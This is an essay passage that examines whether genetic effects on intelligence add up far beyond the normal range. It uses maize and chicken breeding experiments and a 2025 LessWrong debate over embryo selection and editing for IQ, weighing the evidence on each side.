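Hsu gives several reasons to think that the effects of genetic variants on intelligence add up among living people. Relatives resemble one another in test scores roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as expected if the effects are additive. The additive formulas that breeders use to predict the milk yield of cows work well. Natural selection also acts most easily on additive effects, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of alleles that are useful only together.

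Even strong interactions between rare alleles could be almost invisible in such data. If 2 per cent of people carry one allele and 2 per cent carry another, only one person in 2,500 carries both. Hsu uses this to explain why differences between people look additive even though genes interact in complicated ways. For the same reason, we know little about what happens when one person carries many alleles that rarely occur together.

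How worrying this is depends on which alleles are involved. In the last row of the table, the average person already has 19,800 of the 20,000 helpful copies. The best genome would be close to a typical one with its damage repaired, and nearly everyone would already carry any given pair of its alleles. In the first row, half of the copies would have to change, and only one person in a million would have two helpful copies at every one of just ten given sites. The smaller estimate is therefore more credible. But even repairs could increase some property of the brain beyond the point where more of it helps.

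The formula also leaves out drawbacks, though these look mild within the ordinary range. Researchers at a company that sells genetic prediction compared its score for cognitive ability with 20 psychological traits in more than 5,000 American children. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and fewer sleep problems, and did not tend to have more autistic traits. But an allele that is harmless in ordinary combinations can still cause problems when combined with thousands of others that shift development in the same direction.

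Some combination of existing alleles might make a person better at solving problems than anyone has been so far. That possibility is worth examining, even though the figure of 1,500 IQ points has no meaning as a test result.

### What maize and chickens show

Breeders have often moved plants and animals far beyond their original range. In 1896 the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the amount of oil and protein in its kernels, with separate lines for high and low levels. By 2005 the high-oil line had been through 106 generations, according to Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after about 100 generations:

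| | Original maize | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4–6 per cent | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Protein | 8–12 per cent | 32 per cent | 4 per cent |

The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, put the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines at 32 of the original population's standard deviations. If the maize started at 5 per cent oil, the high-oil line ended about 25 standard deviations above its starting point. On a normal curve, fewer than one plant in a thousand trillion would be even eight standard deviations above average, so the best plant in the original field would have had far less oil than selection eventually produced.

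The high lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations, but the low lines reached limits. Their oil fell almost to zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that their protein fell to the minimum a seed needs to survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that when breeders reversed the direction of selection in some low lines after 48 generations, the maize responded quickly. Even those lines therefore still had plenty of genetic variation.

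Some of the gain may have come from new mutations. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 sites in the genome contributed to the difference in oil, and none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. If there were exactly 50 sites with equal effects, and the two alleles at each were equally common at the start, the genomes with the lowest and highest oil would be only 20 standard deviations apart. There must have been more sites, rarer alleles at the start, or mutations along the way. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* found that mutations probably supplied new variation in another maize experiment, even though the plants were highly inbred.

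The maize also shows that extrapolation can be unreliable. *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize* compared the results after 61 generations with forecasts made by extending earlier trends, and at least 9 of the 12 forecasts were seriously wrong. Dudley writes in *From Means to QTL* that interactions between genes may be important in explaining the long-term response, so success in breeding doesn't prove that the effects of genes simply add up.

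Chickens have changed just as dramatically. At 42 days old, a commercial meat chicken of 2001 weighed about 2.67 kilograms, while one from a line left unselected since 1957 weighed 0.54 kilograms, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*. Researchers attribute 85 to 90 per cent of such improvements to genetics. Egg-laying has also risen, according to Hsu, from about one egg a month in wild chickens to almost one a day in farmed hens.

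Breeding meat chickens for fast growth has harmed their health. *Distinct genes and pathways associated with transcriptome differences in early cardiac development* reports irregular heartbeats in 27 per cent of fast-growing birds and 1 per cent of slow-growing ones. Leg problems are also common. *In pursuit of a better broiler* explains that muscle now grows faster than the bones that support it. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes how growth also conflicts with fertility, so breeding companies select mainly for growth in the male line and give more weight to reproduction in the female line.

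Some of this harm arose because breeders selected for what farmers pay for. They could have selected for healthy hearts as well, but growth would have been slower. Strong selection for intelligence could plausibly cause similar problems, because when selection pushes one part of the body far beyond its old range, other parts that used to be adequate can fail.

The experiments are strong evidence against the argument that human intelligence must be near its ceiling because nobody has ever been much cleverer than the cleverest people we know of. No wild chicken ever laid an egg a day, as some domestic hens now do. Even the best individual in a population carries only a small part of the helpful variation, and the rest is spread among everyone else.

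The maize and chicken results are weaker evidence about how far a brain could go. Oil is a single substance, and a kernel can store more of it without working in a new way, whereas thinking depends on many parts of the brain working together. Natural selection also probably never favoured maize as oily as the Illinois lines, but it probably did favour intelligence, so it may already have made the easiest improvements. Turkeys and ostriches were already evidence that a bird could be much heavier than a wild chicken, but we have no such example of a brain much more intelligent than ours.

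Breeders also had a safeguard that a genetic engineer would lack. They grew and measured each generation and discarded the failures, so they could detect a harmful interaction after only a small change. Someone who made thousands of changes to one embryo at once would have to rely on a prediction of their combined effect.

### The debate over embryos and editing

In 2025 this became a practical dispute on the forum LessWrong. The post *How to Make Superbabies* compared two ways of using genetic predictions. Parents who have several embryos through IVF could implant the one with the highest score. Alternatively, a laboratory could edit stem cells and turn them into an embryo, which nobody can yet do in humans. The post estimated the gains for intelligence:

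| Method | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 2 |
| Best of 10 embryos | 6 |
| Best of 100 embryos | 10.5 |
| Best of 500 embryos | 12 |
| 500 edits to one embryo | 50 |

Choosing among more embryos soon adds little, because very high scores are rare. The best of 10 random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 only about 3.04. Editing doesn't have this limit, since each extra edit adds its own effect. For 500 edits to add 50 points, each would need to add only 0.1 points on average. The post's estimate later rose to about 85 points, after some mistakes were corrected and a more accurate score was assumed.

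They said breeders had raised chickens' weight by about 40 standard deviations, mostly by combining existing alleles. But they advised against going much beyond the natural human range at first, because the breeders had many generations to check their results.

A statistician on the forum accepted much of the post's case about preventing disease but doubted the figures for IQ, partly because they relied on extrapolation. Suppose five alleles each add 1 point to an IQ of 100, or each multiply it by 1.01. The result is 105 or 105.1, and researchers studying ordinary people could not tell the two rules apart. With 500 such alleles, the results are 600 and about 14,500. Neither is believable, which illustrates that a good fit in the normal range is little evidence about values far outside it.

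An allele's effect can also reverse when a person has too many others like it. The critic imagined 100 alleles that each raise the level of a brain chemical that most people have too little of. The average person has seven of them, nobody has more than 15, and 15 would be ideal. Every allele would look helpful in the data, but a person given all 100 could be severely ill.

Another objection was that the estimated effects are too large. Suppose that two alleles each truly add 0.1 points, but a study's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. Someone who picks the allele with the higher estimate will expect 0.125 points on average and get 0.1. Choosing the best 500 from thousands of uncertain estimates makes this problem worse. The post's analysis used a statistical method that shrinks uncertain estimates. The critic thought it shrank them too little, but later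 admitted misunderstanding part of the method.

The critic also argued that many alleles may only be correlated with intelligence, and guessed that two-thirds of the effects were not causal. For example, an allele could be common among families who live in newer houses, where children are exposed to less lead. The reply cited other research suggesting that about 82 per cent of the effect was direct.

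Comparisons between siblings can test this, and the results favour the defenders. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* says that genetic scores usually explain about 9 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. The company that studied American children has reported 16.4 per cent for a short reasoning test in Britain, a correlation of about 0.41. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the score's effect was 0.36, or 88 per cent as large. The company has not fully disclosed how it builds the score, but a score made from public data gave a similar pattern.

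It also supports their estimate for embryo selection. Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people, so the best of 10 embryos should gain 15 × 0.36 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 6 points. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the predictor from Herasight, an embryo-screening company, offers a gain of 6 to 9 points. Estimating these gains requires no extrapolation, because the parents could have had any of these children without selection.

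The sibling results are less reassuring about editing. A score can predict well even if it uses letters of DNA that have no effect, because children inherit them in the same long block as nearby letters that do. Editing only the letters with no effect would achieve nothing. The post's calculations were meant to allow for this by estimating which letter in each cluster was the likely cause, but only experiments could show how often those estimates were right.

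Some critics argued more broadly that evolution had already taken the easy gains, leaving alleles that are slightly harmful, have drawbacks or work only in certain genomes. A defender answered that the human gene pool contains well over a thousand IQ points' worth of variation. This figure again comes from Hsu's extrapolation, which would give the same number for a population that had been at its ancestral optimum for thousands of generations. The extrapolation shows that the alleles exist, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't show what they would do together.

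The defenders' best evidence that genetic effects still add up far from the average comes from height. The basketball player Shawn Bradley is about seven standard deviations taller than average, and a genetic study attributed this largely to an unusually high number of common alleles that increase height. But he is one person, chosen for study because he was so tall, and the genetics of height may be simpler than the genetics of intelligence.

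The defenders also proposed checking whether scores remain accurate when they are very high. If the effects level off, people with very high scores should do worse on IQ tests than the formula predicts. This check would be useful, but it covers a narrow range. A score that only one person in 100,000 exceeds is about 4.3 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.41, the predicted IQ for someone with that score is only 126. Some people have much higher IQs, but for reasons the score mostly doesn't capture. Existing data therefore cannot test the formula anywhere near the 150 or 185 that its users predict for an average embryo after 500 edits.
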